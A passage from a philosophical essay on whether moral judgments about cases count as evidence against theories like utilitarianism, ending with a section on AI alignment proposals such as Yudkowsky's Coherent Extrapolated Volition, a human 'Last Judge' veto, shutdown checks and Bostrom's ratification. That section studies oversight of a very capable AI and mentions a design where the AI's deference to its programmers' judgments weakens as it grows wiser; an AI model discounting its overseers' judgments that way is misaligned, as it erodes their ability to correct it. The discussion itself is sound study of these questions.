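One could defend Sidgwick by saying that he needs only the weak axiom, together with the claim in step 6 that no other genuine axioms limit it. Sidgwick says that his argument shows benevolence to be one axiom and does not prove it "sole or supreme". But then utilitarianism rests on his long argument against every rival principle as well as on self-evidence. Hurka observes that this argument barely mentions the duty not to harm people, which many opponents of utilitarianism now regard as central. The omission is serious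 in the sheriff's case, where that duty is at issue.

Sidgwick tried to show that ordinary people accept benevolence. He was confident that a "plain man" would say "unhesitatingly" that it is wrong to pursue his own happiness if that means sacrificing someone else's greater happiness. Hurka replies that Sidgwick had no evidence for this and that many people would find the principle too strict. He doubts even more that the plain man would approve of killing one innocent person to produce slightly greater benefits for others. Sidgwick could explain some of the resistance, since he thought each of us usually does most good by looking after a limited circle of people. That explains our devotion to our families, but it doesn't explain why we refuse to kill one person to benefit others.

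Hurka also gives a counterexample to prudence, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You wake in hospital with temporary amnesia. A nurse tells you that either you had a long and very painful operation yesterday, or you will have a shorter and less painful one today. You would probably hope that you had the operation yesterday, even though your life would then contain more pain. A defender of prudence can reply that the axiom is about choices, and nobody can choose yesterday's pain. But anyone who takes the example seriously at all is letting a judgment about a case count against an axiom.

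Sidgwick's fourth condition already makes other people's judgments relevant to an axiom's credibility. On Skelton's reading, disagreement can take that credibility away, though agreement adds nothing to it. If Ross denies the strong axiom, and Sidgwick has no better reason to suspect Ross's judgment than his own, Sidgwick has to suspend his confidence in the axiom. Ross may have formed his view partly by thinking about promises and accidents, so judgments about such cases can indirectly weaken the axiom's credibility.

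A test based on agreement may even favour judgments about the details of morality over axioms. In lectures to ethical societies, Sidgwick advised his audience to "give up altogether the idea of getting to the bottom of things" and to begin from these details. He observed that thoughtful people often agree on them while disagreeing profoundly about first principles.

Singer therefore needs a reason to think that people who reject his axiom are more likely to be mistaken than he is. He might say that inherited feelings mislead them, but then he has to show that his axiom has a better origin.

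### Where the axiom comes from

Sidgwick was not worried about the origins of his axioms because, he wrote, no theory had discredited them by showing that their causes tended to make them false. This is a low standard, because a coin toss has no tendency to give false answers to yes-or-no questions either, and we have no reason to trust its answers. Singer held the footbridge response to a higher standard when he argued that we would have it whether or not pushing the stranger was worse than throwing the switch. If that is enough to discredit the response, he also has to ask whether we would accept Sidgwick's axioms even if they were false.

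Singer argued in 2005 that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one does not look like a product of evolution. Hume had remarked that people have no natural love of mankind as such, and Singer thought there was a good evolutionary reason for that. He admitted that it would be difficult to separate the moral judgments we owe to evolution and culture from those with a rational basis, but he thought we would have to try if we wanted to avoid moral scepticism.

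Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek tried to show that Sidgwick's axiom of universal benevolence survives Singer's argument, first in a 2012 article and then in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that natural selection favours people who care about themselves, their relatives, their own group and those who return favours. Someone who cared as much about distant strangers would tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection cannot easily explain why anyone accepts universal benevolence. They think reason explains it better. Our ancestors benefited from being able to reason about food and danger, and the same ability lets us understand higher mathematics, which did not help them survive. It may also let us understand that our own good is no more important than anyone else's.

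De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose three tests for a reliable moral intuition. It should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should independently agree with it, and it should have no plausible explanation as the product of evolution or another process that does not track the truth. They use the third test to solve a problem that Sidgwick could not. He found egoism and utilitarianism equally reasonable, although they conflict, and called this the dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why our own interests seem so important to us, whether or not they are. They conclude that the case for egoism is weaker than Sidgwick thought and that benevolence is better supported.

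The philosopher Sharon Street had already challenged this kind of selection among our values. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) presents a dilemma for people who believe that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. If evolution shaped our values without regard to those truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them. If evolution made us able to detect the truths, we need to explain why detecting them helped our ancestors, and it is simpler to suppose that people with certain values had more surviving children. Reflection doesn't help, because we can only assess one value by relying on others with the same history.

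De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that benevolence is not among the values evolution explains. But Sidgwick did not arrive at it by reason alone. He begins with an individual's concern for his own good over a lifetime and extends the idea to everybody. In the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, he derived benevolence from a claim about one's own good. Evolution can therefore account for much of the concern that Sidgwick extends, though reason may account for the extension.

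Culture may also account for some of the extension. Sidgwick describes the golden rule as the popular though inexact form of his axiom of justice, and Christianity taught that rule to almost everyone he knew. Singer distrusts common attitudes to suicide because they come from Christianity, so he needs a reason not to distrust impartiality on the same ground. He could point out that Mozi taught impartial concern in China in the fifth century BC, before Christianity. But people who trade with strangers, or live under the same government as them, have a use for rules that do not depend on who somebody is. Different societies might reach similar ideas for that reason, whether or not the ideas are true.

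*Fresh Air?* describes Singer's target as the assumption that intuitions are a kind of data for testing moral principles. In 2008 the Swedish philosopher Folke Tersman distinguished two ways in which Greene's results might undermine this assumption. If the results discredit only particular intuitions, a person using reflective equilibrium can take account of them as he would of any other facts. If they discredit intuitions in general, they threaten every attempt to justify a moral claim by argument, and Singer's attempt would fail along with Rawls's.

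### Is suffering bad?

Even if benevolence had no evolutionary explanation, a utilitarian would also need a belief about what is good. Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, made this point in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) and again in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Hardly any moral belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that suffering is bad, since animals that did not mind being burnt or bitten left few descendants. If we should give up every value that evolution explains, we must give up this belief too. The axiom of benevolence would then require us to care equally about everyone's good, but it does not imply that anyone's agony is bad. If we can keep our belief about suffering despite its origin, perhaps we can also keep our belief that parents have special duties to their children.

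A utilitarian can answer that we know directly that pain is bad. When I burn my hand, the badness is part of what I feel, so I do not infer it or learn it from custom. A father does not feel his duty to his daughter in this way. This reply is fair, and the evolutionary explanation does not obviously weaken it, since evolution may have given us pain without misleading us about what pain is like. But the reply supports only the judgment that my pain is bad for me. I cannot learn from the feeling that a stranger's pain gives me a reason to act, which is the part of the axiom that egoists deny.

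### Which judgments are left

The table compares some of the judgments in dispute. The answers in the last column are conjectures, since nobody has established the history of any of these beliefs.

| Judgment | Do careful people agree on it? | Could we explain the belief without supposing it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Other things being equal, we ought to produce more good, whoever gets it | Mostly | Perhaps, through reciprocity, religion and life among strangers |
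| We ought always to produce the most good, whoever gets it | No | Less easily |
| Suffering is bad | Nearly all do | Yes |
| Other things being equal, punishing an innocent man is wrong | Mostly, though utilitarians deny that innocence matters in itself | Perhaps, through the practice of punishing cheats |
| Killing with bare hands is worse than killing with a lever | Hardly anyone does, when asked directly | Yes |

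The first two rows are a problem for Singer. The strong version of benevolence is harder to explain away, because selection and custom both favour people who look after their own. But careful thinkers do not agree on it. They mostly agree on the weak version, which is easier to explain by reciprocity and custom, and which lets McCloskey keep his verdict on the sheriff.

Singer could save the axiom by arguing that people accept it against their evolved inclinations, and that only reason could lead them to do so. That would be a reason, not just a preference for his own starting point. It has some force, since people who give up their own advantage for strangers are hardly acting on their most obvious evolved inclinations. But a belief that goes against those inclinations can also be mistaken. Some religious ascetics have believed that all bodily pleasure is bad, and evolution certainly didn't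 favour that belief. Even if evolution doesn't explain the axiom away, the positive case for it must rest on reflection and agreement, where the strong version is weakest.

If Street's argument works against everyone who believes in independent moral truths, it undermines the axiom of benevolence along with the judgments the axiom was supposed to replace. Street concludes that what matters depends on our attitudes, not that nothing matters, so benevolence would bind people whose attitudes support it on reflection. Singer could hardly welcome this, since he complained in 1974 that Rawls's method let different societies have different valid moralities. A utilitarian would no longer have to explain away the verdict on the sheriff, but he would have no independent moral truth to oppose it with.

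It seems more likely that some judgments about particular cases survive together with the weak axiom. None of the three tests that de Lazari-Radek and Singer propose requires a judgment to be general. In Singer's well-known example, you could save a child drowning in a pond, but doing so would ruin your clothes. Almost everyone thinks, even after careful reflection, that you ought to save her. Now suppose that she belongs to a people your own has been fighting for generations. Natural selection does little to explain why you would care about her, so the judgment that you ought to save her passes the last test about as well as benevolence does. Singer could say that he uses the example only to persuade people who already share the judgment, as Amy persuaded Zelda. But his own tests give him no reason to limit it to that use, and he cannot reject the verdict on the sheriff merely because it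 concerns a particular case.

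## What is gained and lost if no judgment can count against a theory

If only some judgments about particular cases survive Singer's attack, it seems sensible to keep testing theories against judgments and to give up any judgment that turns out to have a bad origin. Norman Daniels defended a method of this kind in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979, reprinted 1996). He blamed the difficulty of justifying a moral theory on the view that a theory has only two parts, a set of judgments and a set of principles that yield them. When the two conflict, anyone who holds this view has to give a special status either to the judgments, by calling them intuitions, or to the principles, by calling them self-evident. Daniels found neither option attractive. He was almost as wary of judgments as Singer, and granted that a judgment may reflect only a person's class, culture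 or self-interest, or an accident of history.

Daniels therefore adds a third part. As Weissbord explains, he wants judgments and principles to fit with background theories too, such as a theory of what a person is. Rawls had objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it balances one person's losses against another's gains as if both fell within a single life. If the best theory of persons shows that the boundaries between them are deep, that is a reason to reject utilitarianism that does not depend on anyone's verdict about the sheriff. If the boundaries are shallow, as Derek Parfit later argued, the objection is weaker, and people may have to reconsider verdicts that relied on it. Daniels requires a background theory to support principles on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments under test, because otherwise those judgments would be used as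 evidence for themselves.

Daniels concluded that wide reflective equilibrium is neither conservative nor disguised intuitionism, since any judgment may have to be revised. The dissertation *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* disputes his claim that the method is incompatible with intuitionism. Daniels does seem to overstate the contrast, because an intuitionist can admit that his intuitions are fallible and revise them in response to a good argument.

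### Singer's dilemma

Singer's complaint that so wide a method has very little content is one half of a dilemma:

1. Either the method protects some of our ordinary moral judgments, or it allows us to reject all of them.
2. If it protects some, it is conservative, because no theory can overturn those judgments, however good its grounds.
3. If it allows us to reject all of them, they can play "at best, a minor role" in shaping the theory.
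4. The method then no longer contrasts with foundationalism, which becomes its "limiting case".
5. So the method is either conservative or "close to vacuous".

Carl Knight, a political philosopher at Glasgow, answers this argument in his chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017). He grants, citing Sandberg and Juth's 2011 reply to Singer, that the method is wide enough to allow us to reject all our ordinary moral beliefs. But he points out that Singer moves from the claim that we may reject them to the claim that we will. Singer also assumes that we would then start again from something indubitable, when we might just as well revise our moral beliefs and go on testing them. Knight thinks instead that people who take Singer's evolutionary story seriously will probably give less weight to judgments that favour relatives or express a special horror of direct physical harm, and perhaps more weight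 to impartial ones. Singer would welcome much of this, though it comes from the method he rejects.

In *Fresh Air?*, Tersman notes that Daniels's own version does not count purely empirical theories as background theories, so an account of human evolution would not qualify. Tersman thinks this omission hardly matters. He points out that Rawls meant to exclude judgments made under distorting influences, and if an evolved emotion is such an influence, we can add it to the list.

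Tersman also doubts that anyone could reject every common moral judgment and still have a morality. Most people accept that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. They also accept that if an outcome is better, that is a reason to prefer it. Someone who denied both claims would no longer seem to be talking about what is good. Singer could agree, since these claims are very general and he wants to discard our ordinary verdicts on particular cases. But he would then be accepting that some common judgments constrain a theory, and he would have to explain why only general ones may do so.

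Tersman argues that the charge of vacuity confuses a theory of justification with a moral theory. Reflective equilibrium is not meant to rule out utilitarianism, and a utilitarian can use it. It does rule out some views about justification, such as the moral particularists' view that justified moral beliefs need no general principles behind them. Tersman thinks it also rules out foundationalism, because foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified at least partly by something other than their fit with other beliefs. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, concede more to the foundationalists. They allow that some judgments have credibility of their own, but hold that this is never enough to justify a belief unless the belief also fits with the rest. Their version is easier to defend against Brandt's objection that coherence cannot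 make fictions credible.

These replies refute the claim that the method has no content. But Beisbart and Brun also hold that a general theory of justification should not try to settle which intuitions deserve trust. They compare the method to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which does not list the reliable processes. Two people could therefore follow the method correctly even if one gives great weight to the verdict on the sheriff and the other gives it hardly any. Brandt complained that the method offers no way to decide between general and particular convictions when they conflict. He and Singer are right that adopting it does not settle the dispute between McCloskey and the utilitarians.

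### Little weight and none

A judgment that we may have to reject can still affect which theory we accept, just as employees can do work for a firm that is free to dismiss any or all of them. Calling a judgment revisable means that other considerations could outweigh it, which implies that it has some weight.

Tersman uses a murder case to illustrate how evidence loses weight. In 1986 someone shot the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, as he walked home with his wife Lisbeth. She later picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, and a court convicted him mainly on her word. The court of appeal acquitted him. Lisbeth Palme had heard beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and Pettersson was the only man in the line-up who looked like one. If this hint would have led her to choose him whether or not he was the killer, her choice was no evidence. If she also partly recognised him, her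 choice was some evidence, but too weak to convict him. Neither possibility gives courts a reason to disregard witnesses in general.

We can define the weight of a moral judgment in the same way, as how much more likely careful people would be to make it if the theory it contradicts were false than if the theory were true. Suppose we start out 80 per cent confident in a theory, or at odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Each independent judgment against the theory divides those odds by the judgment's weight. The figures below are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the weight of a real moral judgment.

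| Judgments against the theory | Weight of each | Odds afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 to 1 | 57 per cent |
| One | 1.1 | 4 ÷ 1.1 = 3.64 to 1 | 78 per cent |
| Ten, independent of each other | 1.1 | 4 ÷ 2.59 = 1.54 to 1 | 61 per cent |
| Any number | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80 per cent |

A judgment of weight 1.1 is almost worthless alone, but ten of them count against the theory nearly as much as one good judgment, and fifteen would leave the theory more likely false than true. Weights range from 1, for a judgment that provides no evidence, to infinity, for a judgment that nothing could overturn. Singer's dilemma includes only these two extremes, but every judgment between them is revisable and still counts as evidence.

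Singer's view of how much weight moral judgments deserve has varied. In 1974 he suggested that we might do best to forget our particular moral judgments entirely, which amounts to giving them a weight of 1. At the end of his 2005 article he concluded more cautiously that we have grounds for being "less respectful" of our intuitions, which is consistent with giving them a weight of 1.1. He could also accept that a judgment has considerable weight and still side with the theory, if the theory is very well supported. If he began 99 per cent confident in it, a contrary judgment of weight 3 would only reduce his confidence to 97 per cent.

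In *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, Tedesco (2011) argues for giving intuitions a modest role. In an example he takes from David Sobel, Joe has two good kidneys and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Utilitarianism seems to require Joe to give up a kidney, and many people object that this is too demanding. Sobel answers that the alternative is even more demanding for Sally, who has to die. The objection works only if the losses a theory requires people to bear count for more than the losses it lets them suffer. Brad Hooker, who thinks we should follow the rules with the best results, would let us start from intuitions that are credible without further support. Shelly Kagan, a stricter consequentialist, wants a reason for any distinction like the one between required and allowed losses. Tedesco sides with Kagan because he thinks Greene's experiments suggest that intuitions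 may be little more than a residue of evolution.

The experiments are a poor reason for this, since they compared violent harm with less direct harm and so provide little evidence about whether Joe may keep his kidney. Kagan admits that his demand also has to stop somewhere, and a utilitarian will eventually have no further reason to give for counting everyone's good equally. But Tedesco is right about Singer's dilemma, because we can give our intuitions much less weight without abandoning reflective equilibrium.

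A theorist who gives each judgment little weight may be tempted to compensate by counting a great many of them. Knight describes someone who firmly believes that the state must protect its citizens from terrorism, and less firmly believes in a right to privacy, a right to a public trial, and a limit on detention before trial. If only confident judgments count, as Rawls proposed, this person will end up with principles that let the state do almost anything in the name of safety. Knight would count the weaker beliefs too, because together they may outweigh the firm one.

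But judgments add up in this way only if they are independent. Suppose we know that a woman condemns the sheriff because she was brought up to believe that nobody may kill one innocent person to save others. We could then predict, whether utilitarianism is true or false, that she will condemn a surgeon who kills a patient and uses his organs to save five people. So once we have counted her verdict on the sheriff, her verdict on the surgeon has a weight of 1. If all ten judgments in the table had a common origin of this sort, they would count as one, and our confidence would fall to 78 per cent instead of 61.

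Critics of utilitarianism should therefore be wary of relying on the number of their examples. The sheriff, the surgeon and Williams's case of shooting one man to save nineteen may all draw on the same conviction, and another case of the same kind adds almost nothing. A judgment about Joe's kidney might add more, since nobody in that case kills anyone.

### Old errors lose their veto

People who give considered judgments no weight cannot be held back by the prejudices of their time. Singer recalls that in 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought he could refute hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure, because it could not explain the value of sexual purity. Rashdall was calm, learned and sincere, so his judgment would have passed Rawls's filter. Many readers now would consider it a strength that the theory attaches no value to purity as such.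 More than a century before Rashdall, Bentham argued in manuscripts he did not dare to publish that sex between men, which English law still punished with death, harmed nobody. If he had tested this conclusion against his neighbours' considered judgments, he would have had to doubt it.

Beisbart and Brun mention the belief that animals have no moral standing as another conviction that a bad tradition can hand down. Animals are in an especially weak position because they make no moral judgments that anyone could weigh against ours. Slaves did make such judgments, but the people who wrote down the accepted morality of their societies seldom asked them. A utilitarian does not need to ask, because he counts the suffering of a slave or a pig directly, whatever his contemporaries think.

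We could get much of this benefit by giving prejudices a little weight instead of none. If a prejudice has a weight of 1.1, and everyone who shares it got it from the same source, the probability of a theory that contradicts it falls only from 80 per cent to 78, which a reformer could accept. But people rarely recognize their own prejudices. Rashdall would have given his judgment a weight of 3 or more, and he might have cited the agreement of every decent person he knew as further evidence.

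The best argument for a complete ban on using moral judgments as evidence is that a philosopher might give his own too much weight. Courts likewise exclude some relevant evidence because jurors would make too much of it. But the comparison only partly helps Singer, because a court that excludes a rumour still has fingerprints and documents to go on. If Singer excludes all judgments about particular cases, he has to rely on general ones, and people can overrate those too.

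### Errors in the theory go unnoticed

Sidgwick's argument for utilitarianism needs five premises, not counting the steps he infers from them. Suppose that someone is 95 per cent sure of each, and that a mistake about one would not make a mistake about another more likely. That person should then be only about 77 per cent sure that all five are true. Checking them again one at a time may not help, since each looked right the first time.

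An accountant who calculates that a corner shop made a profit of forty million pounds knows she has made a mistake before she finds it. A utilitarian could likewise treat the conclusion that a sheriff should hang an innocent man as a sign that he may have made a mistake. It might lead him to re-examine the premise about adding up different people's goods, which Hurka found doubtful for other reasons. He might find nothing wrong there and accept the conclusion. But if the judgment that the hanging is wrong has no weight, it gives him no reason to check.

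The Social Darwinists argued that the state should not protect the poor, because doing so would interfere with natural selection. Singer refutes them without appealing to any case, by pointing out that "more evolved" does not mean "better". He is right, but people needed a reason to distrust the theory before anyone had explained the fallacy to them. Someone who saw a hungry family and judged that they ought to have help already had such a reason. When Singer calls reflective equilibrium conservative, he counts the times that judgments about cases have protected bad customs from good theories, but not the times they have protected people from bad theories.

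Beisbart and Brun point out that if nothing limits the revision of judgments, a person could quickly reach equilibrium by choosing any theory he liked and changing all his judgments to match. Philippa Foot imagined a morality whose ultimate principle was that it is wrong to look at hedgehogs by moonlight. Someone who held it could be perfectly consistent, and his theory would be simpler than most. We reject it partly because it does not prohibit cruelty or murder, which is a reason to reject it only if our judgments about cruelty and murder have some weight.

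### Choosing between rival axioms

Utilitarians also use judgments about cases when they argue with one another. Some want to maximise total happiness and others average happiness, and both count everyone equally. Suppose ten people each have 8 units of happiness and we can add ten more with 4 units each. The total rises from 80 to 120, but the average falls from 8 to 6, so the two groups disagree about whether to add them.

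Suppose instead that ten people are in torment, at minus 10 each, and we can add ten others who would suffer slightly less, at minus 8. The average rises from minus 10 to minus 9, so on the average view, creating ten people who do nothing but suffer improves the world. Most people who consider this example, including many utilitarians, think it is a serious objection. Singer could say that he rejects the average view because of a general truth, that adding misery never makes things better. But a defender of the average view can say that her own principle seems just as evident to her, and this example is the obvious reason to think she is wrong.

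Crisp (2016), in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, argues that Sidgwick's method gives utilitarianism no advantage over Ross's theory of prima facie duties. He also thinks that an evolutionary explanation threatens egoism no more than it threatens universal benevolence, so Sidgwick's conflict between the two remains unsolved. De Lazari-Radek and Singer returned to egoism in their reply. If Crisp is right, at least three sets of principles seem evident to the careful people who hold them, and we have no axiom to choose between them.

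Judgments about cases might break the tie, sometimes in the utilitarian's favor. Egoism implies that someone who would gain nothing by saving the child in Singer's pond has no duty to ruin his clothes for her. Nearly everyone judges that he does have that duty, and if that judgment is evidence, it counts against egoism. When Singer rejects such judgments to escape McCloskey's evidence about the sheriff, he also gives up some of his best evidence against egoism.

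Anyone who does not find Sidgwick's axioms evident is also left without a reason to accept what follows from them. When Singer urges the public to give to the poor, he usually begins with the child drowning in the pond, because people trust their judgment that they should save the child and can then see that distance makes no difference. If they came to believe that such judgments are no evidence, they could reject the duty to save the child as easily as the duty to relieve famine. In McCloskey's town, the sheriff would have to tell the innocent man that he must hang because of a principle he does not believe, and that his conviction that this is unjust is no reason at all to doubt the principle. The principle might still be true, but the sheriff could not argue for it from anything the man accepts.

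### Singer changes his mind

By 2014 Singer had given up the preference view and come to believe, with de Lazari-Radek, that only happiness is good in itself. They defended this view against four critics in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016). The axiom of benevolence is compatible with both views, and Hare's logic of moral words pointed towards the preference view, so neither can have led Singer to change his mind.

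Parfit gives a familiar objection to the preference view. A stranger on a train tells you that she is ill, and you form a strong wish that she recover. She does, but you never see or hear of her again. On the simplest version of the preference view, her recovery makes your life go better, although you never notice any difference. Most people find this hard to believe. A defender can restrict the theory to preferences about one's own life, but he would have no reason to do so if our judgment about this case had no weight.

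Hedonists can also say that we know pleasure is good because we feel it. But this does not show that nothing else is good, which is the claim that separates them from most other philosophers. Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that gave you the illusion of a wonderful life until you died. Many people would refuse, apparently because they care about more than how their lives feel. A hedonist can reply that these people are merely attached to their current lives or do not trust the machine. Both replies are sensible, but hedonists would need neither if the judgment could not count against their theory.

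That leaves Sidgwick's appeal to what seems evident on calm reflection. Singer presumably reflected calmly during the decades when he accepted preference utilitarianism, so something must have looked different to him later. If an example like the stranger on the train changed his mind, a judgment about a case helped to overturn his theory. If only general judgments may count against a theory, he needs a general objection to preference utilitarianism that would convince him even if he had never thought of such a case.

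## Where present judgments enter proposals for extrapolated volition

Suppose a friend of Singer's had known in 1980 that he would later give up preference utilitarianism. If she wanted to promote what Singer thought good, she would have had to choose between the opinions he held then and those he would come to hold. Some people who think about the future of AI would choose the later opinions. They propose that an AI far more capable than we are should act on our extrapolated volition, which is what we would want if we knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer.

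Our present moral judgments could enter a procedure for extrapolating volition as input, as part of its design, or as a check on its result. Imagine a court that has to work out what a dead man would have wanted done with his house. The opinions in his letters are the input. The judges' own sense of fairness is part of the design if they use it to decide which letters count. If they reject the result because it would leave his children homeless, they are using a moral judgment as a check.

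### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He begins with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew what you know.

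This is a short-distance extrapolation, because Fred would agree as soon as you opened the boxes. Over a medium distance, he would agree only after a long education, and over a long distance, his present self could not even understand the wish. Yudkowsky thought that friends should keep to short distances, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling for someone else's own good. Between friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to AI, because Fred may have grown up where nobody has heard of AI, and Fred's wishes should still help decide what an AI does.

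The full proposal is that the AI should work out the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, starting from the mind of every living person. Yudkowsky defends this starting point in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article for a website that explained such ideas. He includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, because ignoring powerless people would be unfair. He leaves out animals and the dead, on the ground that living people will provide for them if, on reflection, the living would want to. A reader commented on the article that people could argue just as well for including past or future generations, or for weighting everyone by present influence. The choice is a moral one, and the programmers have to make it before any extrapolation begins.

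The AI then predicts what each person would want if they knew more, had thought longer, and were more like the person they wish to be. It also predicts how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real reason is hatred of Steve, and that Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier wish. The AI therefore leaves the wish out, partly because of a moral conviction Fred already holds.

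Next, the AI looks for wishes that people would share. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so this is not a simple vote. Yudkowsky originally wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example on Arbital, almost everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

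The shared wishes partly determine how the AI acts on them. Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", whose main purpose is to find out what arrangement people would want in its place and then replace itself with that. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky now regards the proposal as an ideal rather than a plan for the near future. On Arbital he advises against trying it with the first very capable AI, which he thinks should do some limited task instead. But people still discuss it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry last revised in April 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, presents it as an alternative to programming in what we think our desires are.

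### How judgments shape the procedure

Calling a procedure "extrapolated volition" does not guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition. Yudkowsky imagines a program that represents Fred as a potted plant and infers his wishes from the waving of the leaves. Nobody would accept this as an account of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky says the task is to define volition so that the result "is what we intuitively want", so designers have to test their definitions against intuitions.

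He applies the same test on Arbital. If a version of the procedure yielded no sense in which people would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, he would suspect that version rather than conclude that people had no such wish. He infers a fault in the method from a judgment about its result, as McCloskey inferred a fault in utilitarianism from his judgment about the sheriff case.

Such reasoning led Yudkowsky to add a correction to his proposal in 2023. He had suggested combining people's wishes through a kind of parliament, an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates bargain over the result. In the original version, if bargaining fails, a lottery makes one delegate dictator. Thomas Cederborg raised the case in which 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If any other dictator would produce a future worth 1 to each person, and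 the hell would be worth −100, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, from the lottery. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would hand over the entire future to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery, although the rule had looked fair before anyone considered the case.

In an earlier design, Yudkowsky also gave the programmers' moral opinions some weight while the AI was learning. The AI would start by assigning a high probability to claims such as "misleading the programmers is unfriendly", where "friendly" stands for whatever the programmers are trying to describe. It could revise these claims, but would rely on them as long as it trusted the programmers' understanding more than its own. The programmers' judgments would therefore count as evidence, but would carry less weight as the AI became wiser.

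### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the AI's predicted outcome before the AI acts and answer only yes or no. If the Judge said no, the AI would not go ahead.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about the Judge's veto, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to them. Yudkowsky thought any good future would contain something that horrified us too. We may be doing something now that our descendants will regard as we regard slavery, and a Judge who also fails to see that it is wrong could stop them from correcting it.

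This is a good argument against a Judge who says no whenever anything shocks him. If he would be shocked by 95 per cent of good futures and by all bad ones, his shock multiplies the odds of a bad future by only about 1.05. But some discoveries are much better evidence. If he would find that everyone had died in 50 per cent of bad futures and in only 1 per cent of good ones, that discovery multiplies the odds by 50. The American of 1800 would have misjudged marriage, but he would have been right to object to a continent with no people on it. A Judge needs to know which of his reactions to trust, so he needs something like the selection of judgments that Rawls and Singer argued about.

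Yudkowsky gives an example that would be difficult for any Judge. Suppose the AI respects individual liberty so strictly that it gives every infant exactly what that infant's own extrapolated mind would want. Infants do not want to become ordinary adults, so they might develop into something their parents cannot recognise. The Judge sees the grieving parents and reads an excellent philosophical defence of what happened to their children. He must then decide whether the parents' grief is a reason to switch the AI off.

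Yudkowsky never quite decided whether to have a Judge. In the body of the essay he left the question to future theory of how to verify an AI. But when a questioner worried that a majority might trample on individual rights, he answered that the Judge "has to say 'Yes' first". He would not write a list of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He also asked what he would advise terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a disaster. He would not want them to write in their own morality, so he thought he should not write in his. He would let the programmers refuse to go on, but not steer the outcome.

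If people can use an off switch often enough, they can choose the outcome by rejecting each one until they get one they like. Yudkowsky would therefore allow the programmers about three attempts at a definition. On Arbital he adds that if a definition passed only after a dozen attempts, it would probably just be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

A check by present judgment works best on a procedure that is already fairly reliable, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a Judge approves every good outcome but also mistakenly approves one bad outcome in five. If 80 per cent of a team's designs are good, a design he approves has a 95 per cent chance of being good, or 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If only 10 per cent are good, the chance is 36 per cent, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). A long run of rejections suggests that the team is more like the second, in which case the Judge's approval is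 much weaker evidence that a design is good.

### Letting better judges decide

The later article keeps a single human check as one option. Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks would have done if they had built such an AI and looked at the result. They might have overruled it because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. But if they had not looked, a programming error could have turned their world into paperclips. He suggests that one person look and answer 1 or 0, and that nobody else learn anything if the answer is 0. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0, so that the programmers could not use what the volunteer saw to steer their next attempt.

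He proposes a different check for the possibility that 90 per cent of people, even after ideal reflection, would want a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI first extrapolates everybody, then the project's contributors, whose extrapolated selves vote on whether the first result is too horrible to allow. If they reject it, the AI tries again without those parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated selves vote again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

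This arrangement protects a decent minority from a cruel majority, but it doesn't allow anyone's present judgment to stop the AI. The contributors may be horrified now by something their extrapolated selves would accept, and only the extrapolated selves vote. If the extrapolation has gone wrong in the same way for everybody, this check may go wrong too, although the volunteer in the room with explosives could still notice the error.

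In 2014, Bostrom discussed a broader version of the Last Judge, which he called ratification. People might first build an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what a second AI would do if they let it pursue humanity's extrapolated volition. They could then decide whether to start the second one. This would catch some disastrous mistakes, but he recognised it would also tempt the people in charge to hold out for a future that suited them better.

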